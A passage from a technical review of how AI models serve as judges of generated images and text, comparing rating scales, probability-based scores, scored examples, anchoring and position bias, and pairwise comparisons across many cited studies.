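| Scale | Among people | Among judges | Between people and judges | Error as a share of the range |
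|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

AI judges agreed with people most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. But the judges agreed with one another slightly more on the 0 to 10 scale than on the others, so agreement among judges is a poor guide to which scale best matches human ratings.

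The best scale varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | What raters scored | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | moral judgments | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
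| MT-Bench | open-ended answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale ranked first on four benchmarks, while the 0–10 scale ranked last on five but first on MT-Bench. With only 25 items per benchmark and no margins of error, some of these differences could be due to chance. Results varied much more between benchmarks than between scales, so the choice of scale matters less than whether the judge can do the task.

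The judges were also least consistent on open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and measured their agreement across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.958 on MoralChoice and 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B reached only 0.479. Reliability was high when tasks were pooled, but it differed between tasks. On the scale from 0 to 5, the judges' average was highly reliable for sentence similarity (0.969) but much less so for summaries (0.573). People's average was reliable for both (0.978 and 0.930).

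The poor result for the 0 to 10 scale may be due more to the raters than to the judges. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. Agreement with the judges also fell more for the men (by 0.088) than for the women (by 0.026). With so few raters, a couple of people who used the 0 to 10 scale unusually could account for much of the difference.

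The advantage of the 0 to 5 scale was fairly stable across judges and settings. It gave the best or equal-best agreement for four of the six judges, and in six of the eight combinations when Llama and Gemini were each tested at four levels of randomness. This makes 0 to 5 a sensible default, but the evidence is too weak to justify replacing a 0 to 10 scale that already works. The study measures absolute agreement, so it doesn't show which scale is best for picking the better of two images.

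### Numbers and words for image judges

The main comparison of scales for generated images is in *MJ-Bench*. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues had fifteen judges rate how well images matched their prompts, using four numerical ranges and two sets of verbal grades, one of which had five grades from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". They measured how often a judge preferred the correct image of a pair and counted ties as errors, so a judge that often gave ties could do much worse than 50%.

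Eight open models scored each image separately. Three other open models and four commercial ones saw both images together. The table gives each group's average accuracy, calculated from the individual judges' results.

| Scale | Eight open judges, separate images | Three open judges, both images | Four commercial judges, both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 15.3% | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| 0 to 5 | 21.3% | 26.3% | 58.8% |
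| 0 to 10 | 21.6% | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 18.8% | 31.6% | 59.9% |
| Five verbal grades | 17.5% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| Ten verbal grades | 19.6% | 25.0% | 60.9% |

The 2024 results from Chen and colleagues don't support their conclusion that judges are generally more accurate and stable with words than with numbers. They repeat it in the abstract of their 2025 version. Across all fifteen judges, the scale from 0 to 10 did best (37.6%), followed by the five verbal grades (35.6%). The advantage for words came from the three open models that saw both images. For the commercial models, the five verbal grades were the worst option on average. GPT-4o got 56.3% with them and between 61.3% and 63.9% with numbers.

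Position bias may also have distorted the results for those three open models. Their accuracies on the 0–10 scale are the same as in another test in the paper, where the correct image always came first. InternVL got 75.8% in that test but 34.8% with the order reversed. Its rise from 27.6% on the 0–5 scale to 75.8% on the 0–10 scale may therefore have little to do with the scale.

No 2025 or 2026 test of score scales on generated images appears to be as well controlled as the text study by Li and colleagues. The closest is the *UniWorld-V2* test on edited images described earlier, but it mainly compares ways of reading a score. It also gives the range as 1 to 5 for the written number and 0 to 5 for the expected score, so the difference in range could account for a little of the 14-point gap between them. In newer work on text, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best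 range changed with the judge and the dataset.

Many trained image judges give their scores as words. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a large set of human ratings of generated images and videos, converts its ratings into five words for training, on the grounds that models understand adjectives more easily than numbers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) tested how much the words matter by training the same judge with different labels. On AI-generated images, which were absent from the training data, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.808 with the usual words from "excellent" to "bad", 0.766 with "one" to "five", and 0.778 with vehicle names. Training can evidently teach a judge to use almost any five labels. A prompted judge has no such training, so its scores depend more on how it already interprets the words.

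Words are also harder to subdivide than numbers. *Next Token Is Enough* (2025) points out that there is no obvious word for a level between "poor" and "bad". A team that wants finer scores from verbal grades needs another source of detail, such as the judge's probabilities for each grade.

### Scores from token probabilities

Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A higher logit means a likelier token. Fu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Image Quality Assessment Ability of LMMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask a judge to rate an image and start its answer with "The quality of this image is". They then read the logits of five possible next words and turn them into probabilities that add up to 1:

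p(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit) over the five words

The score is then the expected score described earlier, with each word standing for a number. *VITAL* (2025) uses the values 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for its five levels. Here are two imaginary images with those values:

| | Excellent (1) | Good (0.75) | Fair (0.5) | Poor (0.25) | Bad (0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 |
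| Second image | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |

For the first image, the sum is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.65. The most likely word for both images is "good", so a judge that wrote only that word would give both 0.75.

The average usually works better for text as well. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Judges using the average did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons, which matches the *UniWorld-V2* result for edited images.

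The first difficulty is getting the probabilities. The rock study could get them for only GPT-4o's 20 most likely answers. The software it used for its other models gave no probabilities, so the study had to accept a single whole number from those models. The format also matters, because a decimal such as 0.75 takes several tokens and so has no single probability to read. *EXPERT* (2025), which grades image captions, changed its GPT-4o judge's scale from 0–1 to 0–10 because the 0–1 scale often produced answers that didn't suit this method.

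The formula also hides cases where the judge was unlikely to use any of the five words. If the five words together have only 2% of the total probability, the formula scales that 2% up to 100% and returns an ordinary-looking score. Where the full probabilities are available, a team can add up the five words' original probabilities and inspect images where the total is low.

When almost all the probability is on one word, the average adds little. If "good" has a probability of 0.99, the score will be very close to 0.75, and a difference of 0.001 between the scores of two such images probably means nothing. Such concentrated probabilities are common in judges trained on a single correct label per image. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* found them in an earlier judge, Q-Align, and trained its own judge on the spread of human ratings instead.

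Tiny score differences can harm training, where dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies them. If every candidate carries out an edit successfully, the generator may learn from noise. *UniWorld-V2* therefore discards groups of images whose scores are all high and nearly equal.

A finely graded score can also be consistently biased. In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) used five recent models, four from the Qwen3.5 family and one from Gemma 4, to score images by subtracting the logit of "poor" from the logit of "good". Compared with human ratings, this score weighted colourfulness too heavily and sharpness too lightly on two sets of photographs. The models had picked up more about quality than their answers showed. On one of those sets, a linear formula fitted to the models' internal visual features reached Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.92 with human ratings,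 while the answers reached 0.54 to 0.80.

On AI-generated images, the "good" minus "poor" scores of the four models tested correlated with human ratings at 0.62 to 0.75. Li, Cai and colleagues raised these correlations to between 0.82 and 0.85 by using human-rated images to rewrite one neuron in each model. This requires access to the model's weights, and the improvement did not carry over to yes-or-no questions or requests for a rating. A team using a commercial model as the judge can still check whether it scores vivid but blurry images too high.

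### Settling on a scale

For a new judge of single images, whole numbers from 0 to 5 or 1 to 5 are a reasonable start. A longer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra levels and those levels match differences people see. A team can test this by scoring the same human-rated images on two scales and comparing the spread of the scores and their agreement with the human ratings. It should then keep the chosen scale, since converting old scores from 0–10 to 0–5 doesn't make them comparable with scores given directly on the 0–5 scale.

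Numbers and words are both defensible, and the *MJ-Bench* results give no reason to switch a commercial judge to verbal grades. Whichever labels a team uses, it should describe what earns each one. *Envision* (2025), a benchmark for sequences of generated images, does this for each level from 0 to 5. For example, a 4 allows only minor deviations, while a 3 allows noticeable errors that leave the main aim intact. These descriptions are more likely to help than the number of levels. *Envision* presents its whole-number scale as a way to avoid both extreme scores and bunching in the middle, but the judges that Zhang and colleagues tested gave mostly 5s on a scale of almost the same length.

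The GPT-4o judge in *EXPERT* uses an eleven-level scale with descriptions for only the even levels, so it has to infer what a 7 means. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) combines described levels from 1 to 10 with fixed deductions. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, takes off 3 points for a wrong number of objects and 4 for a wrong colour. Fixed deductions make a score easier to trace, but the team has to decide whether a wrong colour really is worse than a wrong number of objects.

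The best evidence for describing score levels concerns the top level. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer, its scores on unusual ranges moved closer to its scores on 0 to 5. On difficult user requests, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points fell from 28.8% to 14.1% for the range from 0.74 to 1.48. Listing every permitted number reduced the share only to 24.6%. Neither result shows that the scores became more accurate, and a loosely worded description of the top level could inflate scores.

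If the probabilities are available and spread over several levels, one call is enough for a fine-grained score. Otherwise, a team can run the judge several times with random sampling and average the scores. For the first image in the example above, single scores would vary around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so an average of ten would typically be off by about 0.06. That is accurate enough to separate a good image from a poor one, but not to separate two similar candidates. More calls reduce this random error, but they don't correct a consistent bias, such as scoring images with bright colours too highly.

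## Giving the judge scored examples

A written description of a score level leaves room for interpretation. If a rubric gives a 3 for "noticeable errors", the judge still has to decide how noticeable they must be. A scored example, which is an output of known quality shown with its score or a quality label, can make this clearer. It goes in the prompt before the output to be rated. Researchers call a prompt with no examples zero-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with several few-shot.

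Scored examples might help because they show the judge what a 2 or a 9 looks like, which is hard to put into words for some qualities, such as how strongly a picture should resemble a watercolor. They could also hurt, because the judge may confuse an example with the output it has to rate, or copy the example's score. Each example also adds at least one image to every call, which raises the cost.

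Studies have found that giving the judge scored examples can improve or worsen its ratings. The most useful evidence for image ratings comes from a method that gives the judge several examples of different quality, each similar in content to the image it is rating.

### VIEScore's one-shot test

An early test of scored examples had poor results. Ku and colleagues ran their VIEScore judges with no example and with one, then compared both sets of scores with human ratings. The table gives the correlations without and then with the example.

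| Judge | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.12 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| GPT-4v | 0.37 → 0.27 | 0.31 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.07 |

The correlation fell most for GPT-4o's ratings of perceptual quality, to about zero on three of the seven tasks. Its overall correlation barely changed, probably because its ratings of semantic consistency did not get much worse. GPT-4v got worse on both criteria, and only Gemini's quality ratings improved.

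Ku and colleagues read the judges' written rationales and found that the example images had confused the models. They concluded that the models were poor at handling several images at once. This fits their earlier finding that GPT-4v rated quality less accurately when it also received the source images.

The number of images can't fully explain these results, though. The judge rates quality from the finished image alone, so an example should add only one image, yet GPT-4o lost most on quality, while Gemini gained. The effect also differed between two tasks that both involve three images per case. With an example, Gemini's overall correlation fell from 0.22 to zero for putting a given subject into a photograph, but rose from 0.33 to 0.41 for combining two given subjects.

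In the VIEScore paper, Ku and colleagues also tried giving the judge several examples, but even GPT-4v produced no usable ratings. Newer models, including small open ones, can rate an image after seeing five others. The VIEScore result therefore doesn't rule out using examples, but it is a reason to test them before relying on them.

### Examples of an artistic style

Style transfer redraws a photograph in a style such as cubism or charcoal. Examples suit this task because a judge that knows only the style's name may mistake deliberate abstraction for poor quality. In *StyleJudge*, Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for style transfer and released it that November. Before rating a picture, the judge receives a short text description of the target style and two pairs of images, each showing a photograph and an excellent version of it in that style.

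The judge gives scores from 1 to 10 for style, content preservation and rendering quality. If the content or rendering score is 3 or lower, the overall score is the lower of those two. Otherwise, it is the style score.

StyleJudge has 0.8 billion parameters and learned from the ratings of a much larger teacher model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. To test it, three members of the project team rated 878 pictures, with one rater per picture, after seeing the same two example pairs as the judge. On 728 pictures in the ten styles used for training or for choosing settings, the judge's Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the teacher. On 150 pictures in two unseen styles, it was 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the teacher.

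These correlations are modest. On the 728 pictures, a simple measure of how much each picture differed from the original photograph did better, at about 0.40. Most of the test pictures came from sequences in which a photograph gradually takes on a style, so the amount of change helped predict the rating. The higher figure for unseen styles may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.51.

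The correlations also don't show whether the examples helped. The small model had a correlation of 0.02 before training and without examples, but Lokesh and colleagues did not train a version to grade without examples. They did compare different numbers of example pairs, using 800 pictures and the teacher's scores.

| Example pairs | Exact match with the teacher | Within one point | Mean absolute error |
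|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 12.4% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 22.8% | 43.1% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 28.2% | 54.4% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 19.6% | 44.0% | 2.6 |

The models in the table differ in training as well as in the number of example pairs, so the table does not establish that two pairs are best. The model with no examples was the only untrained one, so the jump to 22.8% combines the effects of training and of the first example. The three-pair model may have done worse than the two-pair model because it was trained on fewer cases (3,860 rather than 5,614). Lokesh and colleagues point out both problems. The table also reports agreement with the teacher, not with people. The teacher's correlation with people is only about 0.33, so a judge can agree more with the teacher without agreeing more with people.

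The choice of examples may have affected how the judge used the scale. Both pairs show excellent results, so neither shows what a 5 looks like. The judge gave only 7% of pictures a score from 4 to 6, while people gave 33% a score in that range. The judge's training could also have caused this, and adding an example of middling quality would be a simple way to check. The judge was also too harsh on some styles and too lenient on others, which a separate correction for each style could reduce.

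### Choosing new examples for every image

Fu and colleagues choose different examples for each image. Their method, IQARAG (January 2026), requires no training, but it needs a collection of photographs that people have already rated. It has four steps:

1. The judge's vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers, processes the new photograph and every photograph in the collection.
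2. The method uses these numbers to find the photographs most similar to the new one.
3. It divides the human quality scale into five equal ranges and takes the most similar photograph from each. If none of the similar photographs falls in a range, that range gets no example.
4. The prompt shows each example with a sentence stating its quality level, followed by the new photograph. The score comes from the judge's word probabilities, as described earlier.

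For a street scene at night, the judge might therefore see five other night streets, ranging from bad to excellent. Fu and colleagues tested three open models on four sets of photographs, using a tenth of each set as the collection of scored examples. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, first without examples and then with them.

| Judge | Average of the four sets | All four sets combined |
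|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.783 → 0.797 | 0.738 → 0.761 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.561 → 0.601 | 0.601 → 0.633 |
| Kimi-VL | 0.821 → 0.825 | 0.774 → 0.809 |

All three judges improved, though mostly by small amounts. The examples barely changed Kimi-VL's ranking within each set but improved its ranking across sets. Different people rated each set, so the same score may represent different quality in different sets. The examples may have shown the judge which standard to apply.

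Fu and colleagues also varied the number of examples for Qwen3-VL. They measured agreement as the average of the Spearman and Pearson correlations:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.797 |

One example slightly reduced agreement, while two or more increased it. The method takes at most one photograph from each quality range, so each extra example also shows the judge another quality level. The improvement may therefore come from covering more of the scale, and five examples of excellent photographs might not have helped.

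Agreement also depended on where the examples came from. When Fu and colleagues took all the examples from one set of ordinary photographs, average agreement on the other three sets fell from 0.777 to 0.751 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.822 to 0.816 for Kimi-VL, but rose from 0.606 to 0.645 for InternVL3.5. Qwen3-VL's drop came entirely from KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images, where its agreement fell from 0.724 to 0.635.

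KADID-10k contains 10,125 distorted versions of only 81 pictures, so when the scored examples come from the same set, the judge may see other versions of the picture it is rating. These are unusually good references. A team rating many outputs for the same few prompts could have a similar advantage, but a team rating images for new prompts would not.

The study covers photographs, not generated images. For a generated portrait with six fingers, the most similar portraits may all have normal hands. They would show the judge what sharp and blurry portraits look like, but not how many points to take off for an extra finger.

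### Medical images, athletic performance and text

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?*, asked models to describe the quality of medical images, such as CT scans and photographs of the retina. Each description had to end with a verdict of good, usable or reject. In one test, the prompt included three examples, one for each verdict, from different types of imaging. GPT-4o then graded the models' descriptions out of 8 by comparing them with expert ones.

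All 14 models tested with and without examples did better with them. GPT-5's score rose from 5.68 to 5.85 and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 4.53 to 5.05. Part of the improvement may be due to the examples showing the models how to write descriptions like the experts'. The points for the verdict alone are better evidence that the models' standards moved closer to the experts', and these also rose for every model, by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. Examples from other types of imaging can evidently help, at least when there are only three levels to tell apart.

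Results for athletic performance were more mixed. In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) had models score videos of figure skating and diving. The models first saw one high-scored and one low-scored example of the same type of move, presented as earlier turns in the conversation. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the official scores and the typical error as a share of the official score range, without and then with the examples.

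| Judge | Skating: correlation | Skating: error | Diving: correlation | Diving: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 or 0.37 → 0.32 | 0.31 or 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| InternVL3.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.26 → 0.15 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
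| InternVL3.5, thinking mode | not tested | not tested | 0.20 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.18 |

The paper gives two different starting figures for Gemini on skating, so it's unclear whether the examples improved its ranking. On diving, the examples reduced the error in four of the five cases but made the ranking worse in three. In thinking mode, InternVL3.5's error fell from 0.25 to 0.18 while its correlation fell almost to zero. The examples apparently helped it give scores in roughly the right range, but did not help it rank the dives.

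Examples helped all five judges assess still images of people exercising. The judges answered questions about body position and saw one example for each possible answer. Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 60.3% to 62.6%. But on one set of fitness videos, its accuracy fell from 51.7% to 46.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Monte e Freitas and colleagues suggest that the example videos made the prompts too long for the models to handle well.

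*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compares several kinds of example for judging text. For each of about 1,750 questions, GPT-5.4 scored four answers one at a time, from 1 to 10. Its judgment on a question counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. Each example was an answer to a different question, with a score that GPT-5.4 itself had given it.

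| Example in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A good answer from the same category | 72.4% |
| A bad answer from the same category | 73.8% |
| One good and one bad answer | about 73% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% |

Each figure has a margin of about two points, so the differences between the kinds of example could be due to chance. The benefit disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer: the judge was right 81.5% of the time without an example and 81.7% with a bad one. Adding one sentence about what to look for in that category raised accuracy more than any example did, to 74.7% with one score per answer and 83.6% with eight.

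The judge received the same example with all four answers, so an example that raised all the scores equally would not have changed the winner. The test therefore shows whether examples improve ranking, but not whether they bring scores closer to those people give.

### Whether examples pull scores towards their own

If an example's score pulls the judge's ratings towards it, high-scoring examples will inflate scores and low-scoring ones will make the judge too harsh. No published study appears to have tested this for image judges that give numerical scores, but two studies of text judges tested similar effects.

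In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. The judge does not see the videos and only compares each answer with a correct one. Its prompt contained four examples with verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues changed the examples but kept the same answers, 200 from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two sets of examples had equal numbers of accept and reject verdicts.

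| Verdicts in the four examples | NExT-QA: answers accepted | MSVD-QA: answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts, for comparison | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With mostly positive examples, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Mostly negative examples had no comparable effect in the other direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so positive examples reinforced that tendency while negative ones had to overcome it first.

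The effect is large, but it was measured with only one set of mostly positive examples, which also contained a different mix of question types. The judge was also weak, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.36 against human verdicts. The examples might affect a stronger model less.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how a meaningless score affects a model's ratings. Eight models rated 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers told the models that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, picked at random from below 4. Average ratings fell clearly for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

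In a closer analysis, mainly of GPT-4.1, adding the earlier score and the note about a revision changed the ratings, but the exact score made little further difference. The models therefore don't seem to have simply moved towards the number in the prompt. In a separate test, neither asking a judge to reason first nor telling it to disregard the information reduced the overall effect.

An earlier score for the same text is a stronger hint than a score for a different image, so ordinary scored examples may have a smaller effect. The result is still a good reason to start a new conversation for each output, so that the judge doesn't see its previous ratings. When a generator revises an image, the judge's prompt should also leave out the previous version's score.

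A team can measure the pull on its own judge with two examples that people have rated, such as a 3 and an 8. The judge rates the same images twice, once with each example. Both examples fit the same scale, so the ratings shouldn't depend on which one is in the prompt. Suppose the average rating is 5.4 with the low example and 6.4 with the high one:

pull = (6.4 − 5.4) / (8 − 3) = 0.2

Each extra point in the example's score then raises the judge's ratings by a fifth of a point. Changing one image's label from 3 to 8 would be a worse test, because the new label sets a more generous standard and a judge that follows the examples correctly should raise its other ratings.

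### Selecting the examples

Little evidence supports giving an image judge a single example. Doing so lowered agreement with human ratings for most of the VIEScore judges and slightly lowered it for Qwen3-VL in the study by Fu and colleagues. Three examples are a reasonable starting point, since in that study they gave about 70% of the improvement that five did. Each example of an edited image must also include the source image, so a judge given three examples has to process eight images to rate one edit.

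The examples should cover the scale, with about as many low scores as high ones. People tend to pick good outputs as examples, and mostly positive examples inflated the verdicts in the study by Ahmad and colleagues. The examples should also include the levels that the judge confuses most. If it recognizes failures but gives 4s to images that people give 3s, an example of a 3 and one of a 4 will probably help more than another obvious failure. Rated images can also serve as anchor images that the judge compares directly with an output.

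Examples should show the same kind of output as the images to be rated and, where possible, the same kinds of flaws. Retrieving new examples for each image can provide closer matches, but the judge then rates each image against a different set. A fixed set is safer when scores have to stay comparable from month to month. Retrieval makes more sense for a varied stream of images, provided the collection of rated images is large enough to contain good matches at several score levels.

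None of these studies tested whether the order of the examples matters. Ahmad and colleagues kept it fixed because earlier work on text had found that order alone could change accuracy by up to 30 points. A team can easily check for this effect by reversing the order and rating the same images again.

The studies also don't compare examples that include reasons with examples that give only a score. Reasons could help by showing which flaw lowered the score. If a portrait gets a 4 because of a sixth finger, a judge that sees only the score may attribute it to the dark background. But the judge may repeat the reason when it rates a different image, so the team should search its explanations for objects and flaws that appear only in the examples.

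The scores on the examples should come from several people who largely agree, because one wrong score can affect every rating the judge gives. Using the judge's own scores, as Lail and Markham did, is easier and may make its ratings more consistent, but those scores don't show the judge how people would have scored the examples.

A good result with one set of examples may not carry over to another. Ahmad and colleagues tested five different examples one at a time, and the share of answers accepted on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. The model that wrote the answers also saw the example, so the judge accounts for only part of this range. With four examples at a time, the range was 53.6% to 57.9%, excluding the mostly positive set. Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing at least four sets of examples and comparing the results with those from a prompt without examples.

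A team can check whether scored examples help an image judge by setting aside some human-rated images, drawing several sets of examples from them, and measuring the judge's agreement with human ratings on the remaining images. If one version of a picture is among the examples, no other version should be in the test. If the examples improve agreement by less than agreement varies between sets, improving the rubric would probably help more.

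## Comparing outputs with each other and with anchor images

Even with scored examples, a judge's standard for a 7 can shift between runs or prompts, and similar images often get the same middling score. Asking the judge which of two images is better avoids both problems, but it takes more calls, introduces position bias and doesn't show how good the winner is.

### Comparisons against separate scores

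In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had three open models judge the same pairs of outputs in two ways, by scoring each output separately and by seeing both and picking the better one. The table shows how often each model preferred the output that people preferred, first with separate scores and then with comparisons.

| Judge | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Edited images (GenAI-Bench) | Edited images (EditScore-Bench) |
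|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1% → 60.5% | 73.4% → 83.9% | 58.3% → 83.7% |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 48.2% → 54.7% | 73.2% → 81.3% | 68.3% → 87.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.7% → 61.9% | 66.4% → 83.1% | 53.4% → 75.0% |

Comparison was more accurate in all but one case. The advantage was much smaller for UnifiedReward, a model trained to grade images and videos. With comparison, its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 67.0% on generated images but fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench.

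Ties account for a large part of the improvement. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored images separately on EditScore-Bench, it gave the right image a higher score in 58.3% of pairs, a lower score in 18.2%, and the same score in 23.5%. Counting each tie as half right would raise its accuracy to about 70%, closing nearly half the gap with direct comparison. The expected score described earlier also breaks most ties and needs only one call per image. The study doesn't test this, so a team that can read its judge's probabilities should try it before switching to comparisons.

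Comparisons were also more stable across repeated runs. Li, Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B five times on the same pairs and measured how well its verdicts agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical verdicts and 0 means chance-level agreement. On four sets of pairs, alpha was between 0.52 and 0.73 when the model scored the two outputs separately, and between 0.66 and 0.86 when it compared them directly.

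In the study's most striking result, a ranking of seven image editors based on comparisons had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, while a ranking based on separate scores reached only 0.36. This is weaker evidence because seven editors is a very small sample and the two rankings had different sources. Qwen3-VL-8B made the comparisons, whereas the scores came from GPT-4.1 and partly from other papers, so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone.

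A judge that is allowed to declare ties tends to do so too often. In *GenArena*, the judge declared a tie in 38% to 39% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner. Its accuracy on these pairs was 54.9% with the tie option and 83.9% without it.

### What a win leaves out

A forced choice produces a winner even when two outputs are equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of text judges, GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average, which could easily be chance. It still picked winners when it compared the answers, but on many questions where the scores barely differed, it often changed its choice when it repeated the comparison.

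Many comparisons together do show how far apart two generators are. *GenArena* converts them into Elo ratings with this formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the ratings of the two generators. On basic edits, GPT Image 1.5 had a rating of 1162 and the runner-up, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, had 1065. The formula gives GPT Image 1.5 a 64% chance of winning a comparison between them. It doesn't show whether either makes acceptable edits, and if every generator improved equally, the ratings would stay the same.

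Comparing every pair also takes far more calls than scoring. For 100 images, it takes 9,900 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains a judge to provide rewards for image generators, has the judge score each image separately, partly for this reason. Comparing each image with only a few others takes fewer calls, but the result depends on which ones the team picks.

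### Swapping the order

The simplest measure of position bias is the share of pairs in which the winner changes when the images swap places. In *TASTE* (2026), a set of AI-generated graphic designs with designers' preferences, this share ranged from 44% for Gemma-3-27B to 87% for Kimi-VL. It fell with size in the Qwen3-VL family, from 78% at 4 billion parameters to 46% at 32 billion. *AesRM* (2026) tested UniRM, a general judge of images and videos, on pairs of generated videos and found shares of 30% and 10% on two benchmarks.

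The usual remedy, which Hu and colleagues used, is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. *ReCAST* (2026) does the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare two ways of training an image generator.

Suppose a judge compares images from generators A and B on 100 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. It prefers A's image in both orders for 42 pairs and B's for 28. For the other 30 pairs, it picks whichever image comes first. If the judge had only seen A's image first, A would have won 72% of the comparisons. With both orders counted, each generator wins 30 of the 60 verdicts on those 30 pairs, so A wins 114 of all 200 verdicts, or 57%.

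Averaging stops the bias from favouring one generator, but it can't recover the judge's view of those 30 pairs. As *Think Before You Score* points out, each pair with conflicting verdicts adds exactly 50% to the average accuracy:

accuracy = 0.5 × share that flips + (1 − share that flips) × accuracy on the rest

In *TASTE*, 46.3% of Qwen3-VL-32B's verdicts flipped, and it agreed with the designers on 56.7% of the consistent ones, for an overall accuracy of about 53.6%. Kimi-VL agreed with them on 65.6% of its consistent pairs, but only 13% of its pairs were consistent. Reporting agreement on consistent pairs alone can therefore make a poor judge look useful.

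Some studies measure position bias by the difference in accuracy between the original order and the reversed one, as *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does. This works only if the better image is usually in the same position. If it comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first image gets 50% in both orders, and the difference is zero. *EditReward* (2025) avoided this by putting the better edit always on the left, then always on the right. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy was 55.3% with the better edit on the left and 50.2% with it on the right. This five-point gap can still understate how often the judge's choice depended on position, because pairs where it chose the left image both times cancel out pairs where it chose the right image both times.

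Teams also have to decide how to count conflicting verdicts. *GenArena* counts them as ties, which is equivalent to giving each side one win. Discarding them would raise A's share in the example from 57% to 60%, because the discarded pairs are probably the closest ones.

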